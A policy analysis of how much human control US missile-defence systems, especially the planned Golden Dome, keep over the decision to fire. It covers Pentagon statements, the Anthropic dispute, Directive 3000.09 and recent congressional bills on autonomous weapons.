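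A captain who turns on Auto-Special has approved a rule in advance, much like the Office of Technology Assessment's example of a rule to fire when a fourth missile rises. But the captain is aboard the ship, knows what else is in the area and can turn the setting off minutes later. When the ship shoots at a long-range ballistic missile, it is usually defending somewhere other than itself, and permission would normally come from a higher headquarters.

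Patriot has two main modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends targets and an operator approves each shot. In automatic mode, the computer engages whatever it has classified as a threat unless the operator intervenes. The Army intended automatic mode mainly for short-range ballistic missiles, which leave the crew very little time. The 2003 shootdowns showed that the mode's safety depends on the computer classifying targets correctly.

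THAAD, the Army's other main missile-defence system, intercepts short- to intermediate-range ballistic missiles near the end of their flight. Its crews also work at consoles near the launchers. The Army has said less publicly about THAAD's settings than about Patriot's. For both systems, a regional air-defence commander normally sets the rules on who may authorise a shot, and can delegate that authority to lower headquarters or the battery. The Missile Defense Agency is now handing THAAD's project office over to the Army, according to the agency's director, Collins, in his *Written Statement* to Congress.

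These systems are most automatic where they defend a small area against something already close. A ship's crew can be fairly sure that a fast, low object heading straight for them is hostile. National defence against intercontinental missiles is the least automatic, partly because the midcourse phase leaves minutes to decide. Golden Dome's boost-phase interceptors would break this pattern, because they would defend the whole country but often leave well under a minute to decide. Their targets might also still be above the country that launched them.

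### Golden Dome's control system

Guetlein has called the control system Golden Dome's "secret sauce". In January 2026 he described it as a "glue layer" that would connect all the weapons' separate control systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. He planned to demonstrate it to the president that summer, connect interceptors to it in 2027, and have an initial defence working in 2028. The group of companies building it grew from six in January to nine by August, as DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported, and the Pentagon had still not published the overall design.

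This layer will rely heavily on AI. Defense One (2025) obtained slides from a closed briefing for industry that included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept". In August 2026, Guetlein said the system has to combine data from military, commercial and sometimes allied sensors, pick the best weapon for each threat, intercept it and check whether the interception worked. He said the main use of AI was to interpret the sensor data, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026).

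He also wants "no seams" between Aegis, THAAD, Patriot and the rest. That is hard to engineer, and it also complicates the question of who can authorise a shot, because each system now has its own settings and its own chain of permission. If one computer can choose between a ship's missile and an interceptor in orbit, somebody has to decide whose permission the shot needs. Northern Command has set up Joint Task Force Gold to operate the new defences, according to Air University's *Golden Dome Will Protect Homeland, Provide Layered Defense, Leaders Say*. But in August 2025 Riki Ellison, who heads the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, thought the military was still working out whether Northern Command or Space Command would be responsible for the weapons in orbit.

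Besides speed, officials have given savings on staff as a reason for automation. One told a conference that more autonomy would let the military "reduce our manning" and so save money, as Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026) reported. The Army has been looking for AI that would let smaller crews run its part of the system, according to GovConWire's *Could AI Boost Golden Dome’s Autonomy?* (2025). The official at the conference also expected AI to present options to decision-makers, which would leave the decision with a person. But saving on staff is as much a reason to automate the midcourse phase, where there is time for a human decision, as the boost phase, where there may not be.

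### "From none to fully automated"

At a missile-defence conference in Alabama on 11 August 2026, Guetlein said he wanted operators to be able to select the amount of automation, "from none to fully automated", because a fight can reach machine speed, faster than people can follow. A month later he told an Air Force conference that in peacetime the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop", with more automation as the threat accelerated. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) quotes the second statement and asks who decides that the threat has accelerated.

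Neither statement specifies which steps it covers, though Guetlein's range sounds like a compromise between people and machines. "Fully automated" could mean that computers assign and fire the weapons after an officer releases the defence, which is roughly what SDI's planners had in mind and is nearly unavoidable in a large attack. It could also mean that computers decide whether an attack is under way. The debate since 1984 has been about this second kind of automation, which for boost-phase interceptors would probably violate the 1987 law, if that law applies to Golden Dome.

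The peacetime setting also has a drawback, because a surprise attack would come while the system was on its slowest setting. To allow time for a human decision against missiles in their boost phase, the Pentagon would have to buy more interceptors or accept losing some of the early shots. If it sizes the constellation for automatic firing, the "100% human-in-the-loop" setting will exist, but commanders will know that using it means giving up part of the defence. I expect them to feel strong pressure to leave the automation on.

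Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome and accept that no human chain of command could handle thousands of tracks at once, but they object that Guetlein treats a question of authority as an engineering feature. They want to know which engagements the system would refuse, what it would do with an object that looks like both a launch and a piece of debris, and what happens once an adversary learns what makes operators increase the automation.

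They point to three recent failures that happened after the sensors had worked. In December 2023, drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights, and nobody there had the authority to act. In January 2024, an attack drone reached Tower 22, a base in Jordan, while a friendly drone was returning. No one fired, and the attack drone killed three American soldiers. In the Red Sea, warships shot down hundreds of cheap drones with interceptors that cost a hundred times as much.

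Tower 22 is the most relevant of these, but it doesn't clearly support either side. A faster system might have saved the soldiers, but only if it could tell the attacking drone from the friendly one. Otherwise, an automatic setting would have risked shooting down the friendly drone. In a similar incident, the friendly aircraft could have a crew.

One proposed model for improvement is Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds with no human involved. Officials wrote the rules beforehand and have rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. Automating the release of interceptors is riskier, however, because an error would launch them rather than just send people to shelters unnecessarily. The United States also has no comparable record of real attacks to rehearse against, at least for intercontinental missiles.

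### The June 2026 test

On 23 June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that a Golden Dome test at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico had used a system called Dynamic Defense Autonomous Defeat. He wrote that the system had "flawlessly and autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated a multitude of incoming threats", according to Defense Daily's *Without Reconciliation, ‘There Is No Golden Dome Because There Is No Funding’* (2026). He said the threats were drones and cruise missiles, and that the system used directed energy, meaning lasers and similar weapons.

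Guetlein said the June test met every objective and put more threats in the air than any earlier test at White Sands. His deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, said that this test and one the previous autumn were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons. Guetlein would say only that the autumn test was a bullseye hit and showed that the programme's approach to command and control was right. The Debrief (2026) noted that the Pentagon released no technical details of the June test.

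The June test is good evidence that one network can detect, assign and destroy several targets with little or no human help, though it is unclear how much help people gave. Hegseth also said that he had watched "elite warfighters" work with the new technology, so people may have approved the engagements or been ready to stop them. "Autonomously" could describe anything from a computer choosing its own targets to a laser tracking a drone that an operator had selected.

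The event provides very little evidence about defence against ballistic missiles, because Hegseth named none among the targets. A typical cruise missile covers about 7.5 kilometres in 30 seconds, while an intercontinental warhead coasting through space covers about 210. The sensors and weapons are different too. A laser that burns through a drone a few kilometres away is no use against a missile rising from the middle of a continent. Guetlein compared the event favourably with a 2019 test in which two ground-based interceptors engaged an intercontinental-range target, but he was comparing how hard the tests were to plan and run. The 2019 test is much better evidence about defence against long-range missiles.

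A test range also removes the hardest part of the decision, which is judging whether an attack is real or whether one of the objects might be a satellite launch. Everyone at White Sands knew that the objects were targets, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a computer could make that judgement.

### Porter's case for full autonomy

Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, made the clearest argument for removing people altogether. In August 2025 she told Ellison's audience that "there's not going to be a man" in the loop, on the loop, or anywhere near it. *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025) reported her remarks as a claim that machines, instead of generals in bunkers, must run the system.

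Porter's argument starts with the size of the attack. Trump's order changed the goal from stopping a few missiles from a country like North Korea to stopping whatever Russia or China could launch. The defence must therefore match many interceptors, in many places, to many missiles of different kinds. The enemy will also jam communications and satellite navigation, so each piece of the defence must be able to make decisions on its own when it is cut off from the rest. Porter concluded that commanders would have no single picture of the battle, because no central point would receive all the data in time. She said engineers should format the data for other machines, even if humans could not understand it.

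She worked out a figure only for hypersonic weapons, which glide and manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere. An interceptor chasing one receives updates on the target's position as it flies. It will miss unless its own sensor finds the target within about seven seconds of the last update. She said even ten seconds would be too short to involve a person.

This is true, but the seven seconds come after someone has decided to fire, when the interceptor is already in the air, so they don't measure how long anyone had to authorise the launch. The figure does show that guidance must be automatic, which it already is in every system now in service.

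Her point about communications is much stronger. If satellites need an order from the ground and the enemy jams the link, they will do nothing, and the enemy will have defeated the defence without shooting at it. A commander could send the release order early, to cover the next ten minutes, so the satellites could act without contact. That would preserve a human decision in many attacks, but it wouldn't help if the jamming began before the launch, which a competent attacker would presumably try to arrange.

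Porter also warned that the sensors would receive noisy and deliberately faked data, that an enemy could corrupt the AI systems, and that there is little real data to train them on. She presented these as engineering problems for the country's best people to solve. They are also reasons to doubt that a fully autonomous system would hold fire when it should. She wanted the experiments to begin immediately, even in cases easy enough for a person to handle, because otherwise the military would never break its "dependency on the human-in-the-loop".

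The two other former officials in the discussion backed her. John Rood, who now runs a space company, agreed that the data would have to move faster than human speed. Michael Griffin, a former under secretary of defense who worked on SDI, strongly agreed about starting on autonomy early. But he called shooting at boosters from orbit "a fool's errand", because any one interceptor has less than a one percent chance of being close enough to a particular missile before its booster burns out. He would design orbital interceptors for the midcourse phase, where they have 10 or 20 minutes.

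If the Pentagon took Griffin's advice, the argument that there are only seconds to decide would be much weaker, because 10 or 20 minutes is long enough for a person to decide whether the United States is under attack. Porter's arguments about numbers and jamming would still be good reasons to automate the assignment of weapons.

### What others say against it

Guetlein is in effect Porter's most important opponent, although she praised his priorities. Guetlein has promised a setting with no automation, and Porter said the system could not work that way. The disagreement affects the design, because a setting without automation needs reliable links to a command post, a picture that an officer can understand and enough interceptors to allow for the delay. If engineers follow Porter and build the data for machines alone, the less automated settings in Guetlein's range may exist but be useless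 in a large attack.

Stein and colleagues object to the speed itself because it puts peaceful launches at risk. Porter didn't address mistaken firing, and none of her arguments would make it less likely.

Other critics write about military AI in general, so their arguments apply to Golden Dome only indirectly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that a targeting program can give confident but wrong answers in conditions it wasn't trained for, and that neither operators nor current systems can reliably notice in time. It adds that people who supervise fast systems end up approving whatever those systems recommend. The first point counts against Porter, but the second partly supports her, since a supervisor who approves everything adds delay but no judgement. *Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, warns that automated systems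 may confirm one another's errors when they act on incomplete data. That seems a real danger for a network in which satellites pass data to each other in a form no human reads.

In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University propose a compromise. They argue that a veto over each strike comes too late, because by then algorithms have already positioned the forces and ranked the targets. They would instead build the commander's intentions and limits into the software from the start, using a mathematical weighting that damps some kinds of machine behaviour and allows others. The proposal is quite abstract, and they don't work through a missile attack. Like a rule the president approves in advance, it would keep human choices in the system, but nobody would judge whether a particular alarm is real.

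### The interceptors and their funding

The orbital interceptors are still in development. The Space Force is running a four-stage prize competition to develop them, and in August 2026 Guetlein said the first stage had just closed, with every competitor going on to the second. In the first stage, companies had to complete a design and test components. In the next three, they must build hardware that can go into space, show that it works there, and show that it works with the rest of Golden Dome. The Pentagon will decide whether to buy it in quantity only after that. The Space Force wants interceptors that can hit gliding weapons as well as missiles in their boost and midcourse phases, and hopes to demonstrate them in orbit by 2028.

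According to the U.S. Space Force's *Golden Dome for America*, the service chose Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory in July as independent technical adviser on the interceptors. The same month, the Space Development Agency ordered 36 more missile-tracking satellites for about $1.75 billion.

Gopalaswamy and Dant noticed that the awards so far have paid for interceptors, satellites and launches, but not for the rules that connect a detection to a shot, or for tests of those rules. The nine companies working on the control system are presumably building some of this out of public view. If the interceptors are finished before the rules, their speed and number will already have determined how long anyone has to decide whether to fire. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* (2026) reported that American forces overseas could also use the control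 system, so its settings may eventually affect more than homeland defence.

A lack of money may stop the programme before any of this is settled. Golden Dome gets most of its money from a 2025 budget law that provided $25 billion, and in August Guetlein warned that without another such law there would be "no Golden Dome". Defense Daily reported that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which will probably make passing one harder.

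### The dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026, a hypothetical missile attack became part of a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

*Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor on 24 February, first reported an early December exchange between the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to the article, Michael asked whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's AI could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should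 check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said every version of the contract the company proposed would have allowed missile defence.

Three days later, The Washington Post reported the same exchange in a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). According to the story, the meeting took place in January and the hypothetical weapon was an intercontinental missile. A defence official said Amodei answered, roughly, that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic again denied this.

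Michael later gave his own version on a podcast, after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael said the company offered an exception when he presented the missile scenario and another when he raised drone swarms. He said he objected to this approach because he couldn't predict every use the military might have for AI over the next 20 years. Pirate Wires, which also interviewed him, reported that Anthropic was amenable to automation in Golden Dome.

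The two sides still disagree about what Amodei said at first, but Michael's own account supports Anthropic's claim that it was willing to allow missile defence. Their real dispute was over who sets the limits. Nothing in these reports shows that the Pentagon planned to let Claude, a general-purpose language model, fire interceptors.

Michael's reasoning is more useful than the quarrel for understanding Golden Dome. He imagined having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said that a human operator might not be able to tell what to shoot at, but that an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would take place in space and target only an attacking weapon.

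That argument for tolerating mistaken defensive fire is reasonable once the defence knows that a weapon is on its way. But it assumes the answer to the hardest question, whether the object is a weapon heading for the United States. The example is also a poor fit for orbital interceptors. When asked whether they could hit hypersonic weapons, Griffin said probably not, because an interceptor would first have to survive entering the atmosphere and couldn't see its target for part of the way down.

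## Do newer rules on AI and nuclear weapons cover missile defence?

The newer rules mostly don't cover missile defence. Since 2022, American officials and lawmakers have proposed or adopted several rules to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, but nearly all apply only to the use of a nuclear weapon. Golden Dome's planned interceptors destroy missiles by colliding with them, so a computer could fire them without breaking any of these rules. Broader rules on autonomous weapons do cover missile defence, but they call for reviews, reports or supervision rather than a human decision to fire. Section 224, the 1987 provision on SDI, still comes closest to requiring that decision, but it applies only until the end of the post-boost phase.

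### Rules about nuclear launch

In 2022 the Biden administration made it policy to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. A later administration can drop a policy much more easily than a statute, so in April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, all Democrats, and Representative Ken Buck, a Republican, introduced a bill to put a similar rule into law. Their Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act would have barred federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system "not subject to meaningful human control", according to the news site TechYes, which quotes both the policy and the bill. Congress never voted on the bill, and it lapsed in January 2025.

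Neither text mentions missile defence, but the word "informing" in the 2022 policy comes close to covering it. A president deciding whether to retaliate depends on satellite warnings, so the policy arguably requires a person to check those warnings before they reach the White House. The same satellites would alert a boost-phase defence. Under that reading, a computer could launch hundreds of interceptors on evidence that a person would have to check before the president received it.

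Extending the 2023 bill to missile defence would not have worked well either. Its sponsors defined meaningful human control as control over the choice of targets and the time, place and manner of the attack. That standard is sensible for a nuclear strike, which a president orders once, but a defence against a large attack could not meet it because nobody can choose targets for thousands of interceptors within minutes.

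President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 on the need to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. Earlier that year Paul Dean, a State Department official, had urged China and Russia to match a similar commitment by the United States, Britain and France, so Xi's agreement was a real change. But it was a political statement with no means of checking compliance, and Biden left office two months later. It also covered only the use of nuclear weapons, and neither president promised that a person would check a warning of attack or approve firing missile defences.

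A month after the Lima meeting, Congress included a related policy in the defence act for fiscal 2025. The House passed the act by 281 votes to 140 and the Senate by 85 to 14, and Biden signed it on 23 December 2024. Under the policy, the use of AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders, or the checks that show an order is genuine. This protects the steps after a president's decision, and Congress seems to have assumed that the president would make that decision. The policy does not cover non-nuclear interceptors.

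All these rules depend on the kind of warhead, whatever the weapon's purpose. They would have covered SDI's defensive X-ray laser, which needed a nuclear explosion to work. They would also cover nuclear-armed interceptors like those of Safeguard, the American missile defence of the 1970s. The drafters were worried about a computer starting a nuclear war, so they understandably paid little attention to interceptors that carry no explosive.

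### The Pentagon's directive and its exceptions

The Pentagon's own rules on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, apply regardless of the type of warhead. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter first issued the directive in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the Pentagon revised it in 2023. Its basic requirement is that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force.

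This standard doesn't require manual control. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary named after the annual National Defense Authorization Act, quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person might assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. On that reading, a commander who switches on a missile defence at the start of a crisis may have exercised enough judgement, even if the computer opens fire two days later. Section 224 probably forbids this for boost-phase defences.

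The directive's main safeguard is a review by senior officials. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a similar group must approve it again before the military uses it.

Some defensive weapons are exempt from this review. A crew can let a supervised weapon choose and attack targets on its own if the weapon is protecting a base, or a ship or vehicle with people aboard, from attacks too fast or too numerous for the crew to handle. The targets must be objects rather than people. The automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis fit this description fairly well.

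Golden Dome's orbital interceptors, which would hit missiles over Asia to protect North America, do not qualify for the exemption for "local defense". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's own bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, defines that term as defence of a specific area or a valuable asset for a specific period. The bill also equates it with "point defense", which normally means defending something like an airfield, so it would be hard to argue that the whole United States counts as a specific area.

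Another exemption covers supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. The Pentagon might argue that a satellite shooting at an anti-satellite weapon qualifies. This kind of self-defence also seems to fall outside section 224, so it may be the easiest part of a space-based defence to automate.

An automatic mode for Golden Dome would therefore need senior approval, unless the deputy secretary of defense waived the review because of "urgent military need". General Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, reports to the same deputy secretary (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The official who could waive the review is thus also responsible for getting Golden Dome built on time.

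The directive may soon change anyway. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, to update it within 90 days and then review it every year. He told the department to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, according to a news report in Small Wars Journal, but also to adopt systems that respect the chain of command. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026 suggests the update might favour faster deployment. He wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

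One question for the rewrite is whether software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that it should. The question matters particularly for Golden Dome, because the control system that Guetlein calls a "glue layer" is this kind of software. If the Pentagon reviews only the individual weapons, it could approve each interceptor and never examine the program that decides when to fire them.

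### What Congress has asked of Golden Dome

The lawmakers most enthusiastic about Golden Dome wrote the phrase that sounds most like a rule on human control. In June 2025 the Republican senators Dan Sullivan and Kevin Cramer introduced the *GOLDEN DOME Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. It would give the defense secretary a year to write a missile-defence strategy, which would have to "designate a clear human chain of command for control of such systems and responses". The bill went to the Armed Services Committee and has not become law.

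A chain of command establishes who is responsible, but it doesn't require anyone in it to approve a shot. An admiral can command a defence that fires automatically, as a ship's captain does when Aegis is on its most automatic setting. Sullivan and Cramer's wording would still have been useful, because it is not yet entirely clear whether Northern Command or Space Command would be responsible for weapons in orbit, and nobody can make an affirmative decision until that is settled.

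Sullivan and Cramer also wanted to speed up Golden Dome by exempting it from the Pentagon's usual procedures for setting requirements and buying weapons. They did not list Directive 3000.09 among the exemptions. Their bill calls for live-fire tests of the essential weapons twice a year and requires the Pentagon to give Congress a detailed plan at least 90 days before each test. Those plans would have given members a regular chance to ask how much of the firing was automatic.

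The fiscal 2026 defence act, which did become law, has no comparable phrase among its main missile-defence provisions. The House Armed Services Committee's *Strengthening Strategic Deterrence, Missile Defense, & National Defense Space Capabilities* summarises these as a new national policy that matches Trump's goals, a plan for achieving those goals, and more money for development and testing. The act also forbids the Pentagon to reduce the alert status of the land-based nuclear missiles, which preserves the time pressure on a president deciding whether to retaliate.

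The act passed the House committee by 55 votes to 2 and the Senate committee by 26 to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The final votes were 312 to 112 in the House and 77 to 20 in the Senate, and Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025.

The most relevant part of the act is section 1061, on waivers. If the Pentagon excuses an autonomous weapon from Directive 3000.09, it must tell the defence committees within 30 days and explain, in unclassified form, the reasons, the weapon and how long the waiver should last. Congress had already required the Pentagon to give a briefing on any change to the directive and to report each year, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves. In principle, Congress would therefore soon learn of an automatic mode for Golden Dome. But the Pentagon has to give notice of a waiver only after granting it, and Basumallik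 and colleagues point out that it need not report again if the waiver lasts longer than expected.

Congress also told the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The assessment might miss the software that matters most here, because a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. A program that advises a small crew on whether to release interceptors could easily have fewer users. It would also be exempt while still in development, when changing the design is cheapest.

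### The fiscal 2027 bills

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve a defence bill containing the most detailed rules on autonomous weapons that Congress has yet considered. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traces most of the wording to a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and substantial parts to a proposal by another Democrat, Mark Kelly. The Republican majority accepted the text into its own draft.

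The committee's text would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", close to what Markey and his colleagues wanted in 2023. Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* describes a similar ban in a separate Senate bill, S. 4113. Gillibrand also wanted to keep AI out of nuclear targeting, according to Liang, but the committee left that out. None of these proposals would affect non-nuclear interceptors.

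The rest of the text goes further and would require that operators be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record how it selected its targets, and the Pentagon would keep a register of failures and near misses. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Kelly aimed to preserve "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Kelly voted against the whole bill anyway because of its cost.

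These rules would allow missile defences with a person on the loop. A system that fires after a two-minute countdown unless an officer stops it would probably comply, although section 224 forbids such a system in the boost phase. If the Senate text became law, the Pentagon would have to obey both it and section 224, because courts are reluctant to conclude that a general law has implicitly repealed an older, more specific one.

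The proposed ban might also exclude missile defence because it concerns lethal force. It would bar the use of AI to apply such force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). A ballistic missile has nobody aboard, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that shooting one down isn't lethal force. That argument works only if the target really is a missile. If a computer mistook a crewed rocket for a missile and shot it down, it would be using lethal force without anyone having intended it.

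The House committee's version would require less. The Pentagon would have a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and would have to establish who is responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" their use. It would also have to write guidelines for AI that recommends or strongly influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. These guidelines could be more useful for Golden Dome than they appear, because the officer who presses the button relies mostly on a computer's assessment.

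Neither version had become law by 8 December 2026. The Senate bill stalled in July, when a motion to begin debate got 50 votes to 46 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026) but needed 60. The House had passed its own bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). On 8 December the two chambers released separate versions (Aviation Week, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*, 2026). Committee language often changes at this stage, so the June text is better evidence of what senators were willing to support than of what the law will require.

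The House's December version restricts space-based interceptors. Smith reports that the Pentagon would need an independent estimate of their lifetime cost and would have to keep them affordable. It could not sign a contract for full-rate production until it had given the armed services committees certain information. These conditions are mostly about money, but a strict cost limit also gives the programme a reason to design for automatic firing, because allowing time for a human decision requires extra interceptors.

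### Where the gap is

A simple way to compare these rules is to ask whether a computer could start firing non-nuclear interceptors with no human decision at the time:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Could a computer start firing by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill on nuclear launch | Lapsed without a vote | Yes |
| Biden–Xi statement | Not binding | Yes |
| Fiscal 2025 policy on nuclear orders | Law | Yes |
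| Directive 3000.09 | In force, rewrite ordered | Yes, with senior approval or a waiver |
| GOLDEN DOME Act | Not law | Yes, under a named commander |
| Fiscal 2026 act | Law | Yes, but Congress must hear of any waiver |
| Senate committee text for fiscal 2027 | Not law | Probably, if an operator can stop it |
| Section 224 of the 1987 act | Law | No in boost and post-boost, yes afterwards |

The clearest gap is in the midcourse and terminal phases, where none of these statutes requires a person to approve the firing. In the boost phase, there is a gap if the Pentagon interprets section 224 as having lapsed when SDI ended, or counts switching the defence on beforehand as an affirmative decision. Congress could settle both points in a sentence or two by naming Golden Dome and requiring that the decision come after sensors have detected a launch.

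### Should Congress close it?

One reason to do so is that defensive fire is harder to separate from nuclear launch than the rules imply. Biden and Xi agreed that a human should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but a mistaken American defensive salvo could leave a Chinese leader only minutes to make that decision. Human control over nuclear launch is a weaker safeguard if an automatic system can create the emergency that forces the decision.

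A human decision in the midcourse phase also has very few drawbacks. The crews in Alaska and Colorado already work in a way that would comply with a rule requiring one, and the rule would stop officials from removing people just to save on staff.

Congress would also find it easier to act before the Pentagon decides how many orbital interceptors to buy. Requiring human approval for a defence already sized for automatic firing would make a very expensive system less effective, and Congress would be under great pressure to grant an exception.

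Supporters of leaving the law alone can reply that hesitation does more harm in defence than in retaliation, and that jamming could keep an order from reaching the satellites. A public rule would also help an enemy choose targets, because disrupting one command post or radio link might delay the whole defence.

A badly written law could also do damage. If Congress required human approval for all missile defence, it might disable the automatic modes that protect ships and bases from a sudden barrage. Basumallik and colleagues warn that detailed rules on autonomous weapons may become outdated, and suggest that they could expire after a year or two so that Congress has to review them. But expiry would suit a test programme better than a permanent defence, because engineers can't easily redesign satellites already in orbit when the law changes.

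I think these objections support a narrow rule better than they support having no rule. Congress could exempt local defence, as the Pentagon's directive already does. It could also let one order cover ten minutes of firing, which would deal with some jamming, though not with jamming that starts before the launch. Someone who thinks such jamming is likely has a serious argument for automatic firing in the boost phase, but that argument supports repealing or amending section 224 openly, not relying on doubts about whether it still applies.

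Gillibrand's bill offers a milder option. It would treat autonomous weapons as "high-consequence" uses of AI, which a very senior official would have to approve in writing. The Pentagon would normally have to notify Congress at least 15 days before first using them in operations and identify the "accountable human decision-makers". This would not guarantee that a person makes the decision when missiles are launched, but it would tell members of Congress who is supposed to make it, which Tsongas and Biden did not learn in 1984.

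### Public opinion and the officers' views

In December 2020 the polling company Ipsos asked nearly 19,000 adults in 28 countries how they felt about the use in war of weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. About 62 percent were opposed and 21 percent in favour. In the United States, 55 percent were opposed. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against these weapons, paid for the survey.

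The question was about lethal weapons in general, so the answers are weak evidence of what people think about missile defence. People who object to a machine targeting soldiers may not mind one that hits an unmanned missile heading for a city. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found evidence of this kind of shift in a 2016 survey experiment, in which Americans were more willing to accept autonomous weapons when he described them as protecting American troops. No major pollster seems to have asked whether a computer should be allowed to fire national missile-defence interceptors by itself, and the answers would probably depend heavily on whether the question mentioned false alarms.

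Campaigners in Washington have focused on AI in general. In October 2026 Allison McManus urged Congress to put strong limits on military AI into the fiscal 2027 act, in the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed the five-second minimum for lethal decisions but exempted the interception of incoming weapons. Much of the pressure on Congress this year came from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which both sides eventually accepted missile defence as a legitimate use of AI, so it is not surprising that the bills say so little about missile defence.

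Military officers have been firmest about limiting AI when discussing nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre until he retired in 2020, was enthusiastic about military AI, but in 2019 he called nuclear command and control the "one area where I pause". General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told a conference in October 2024 that AI would help with nuclear decisions but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us".

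Some in the field would consider automating even retaliation. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both taught or wrote about nuclear deterrence for the Air Force, argued that faster missiles were leaving a president too little time to respond. They proposed that the United States consider an automated system that could order retaliation on instructions a president had chosen beforehand. DARPA had made the same argument about speed in 1983 for missile defence, where a mistake would be less serious.
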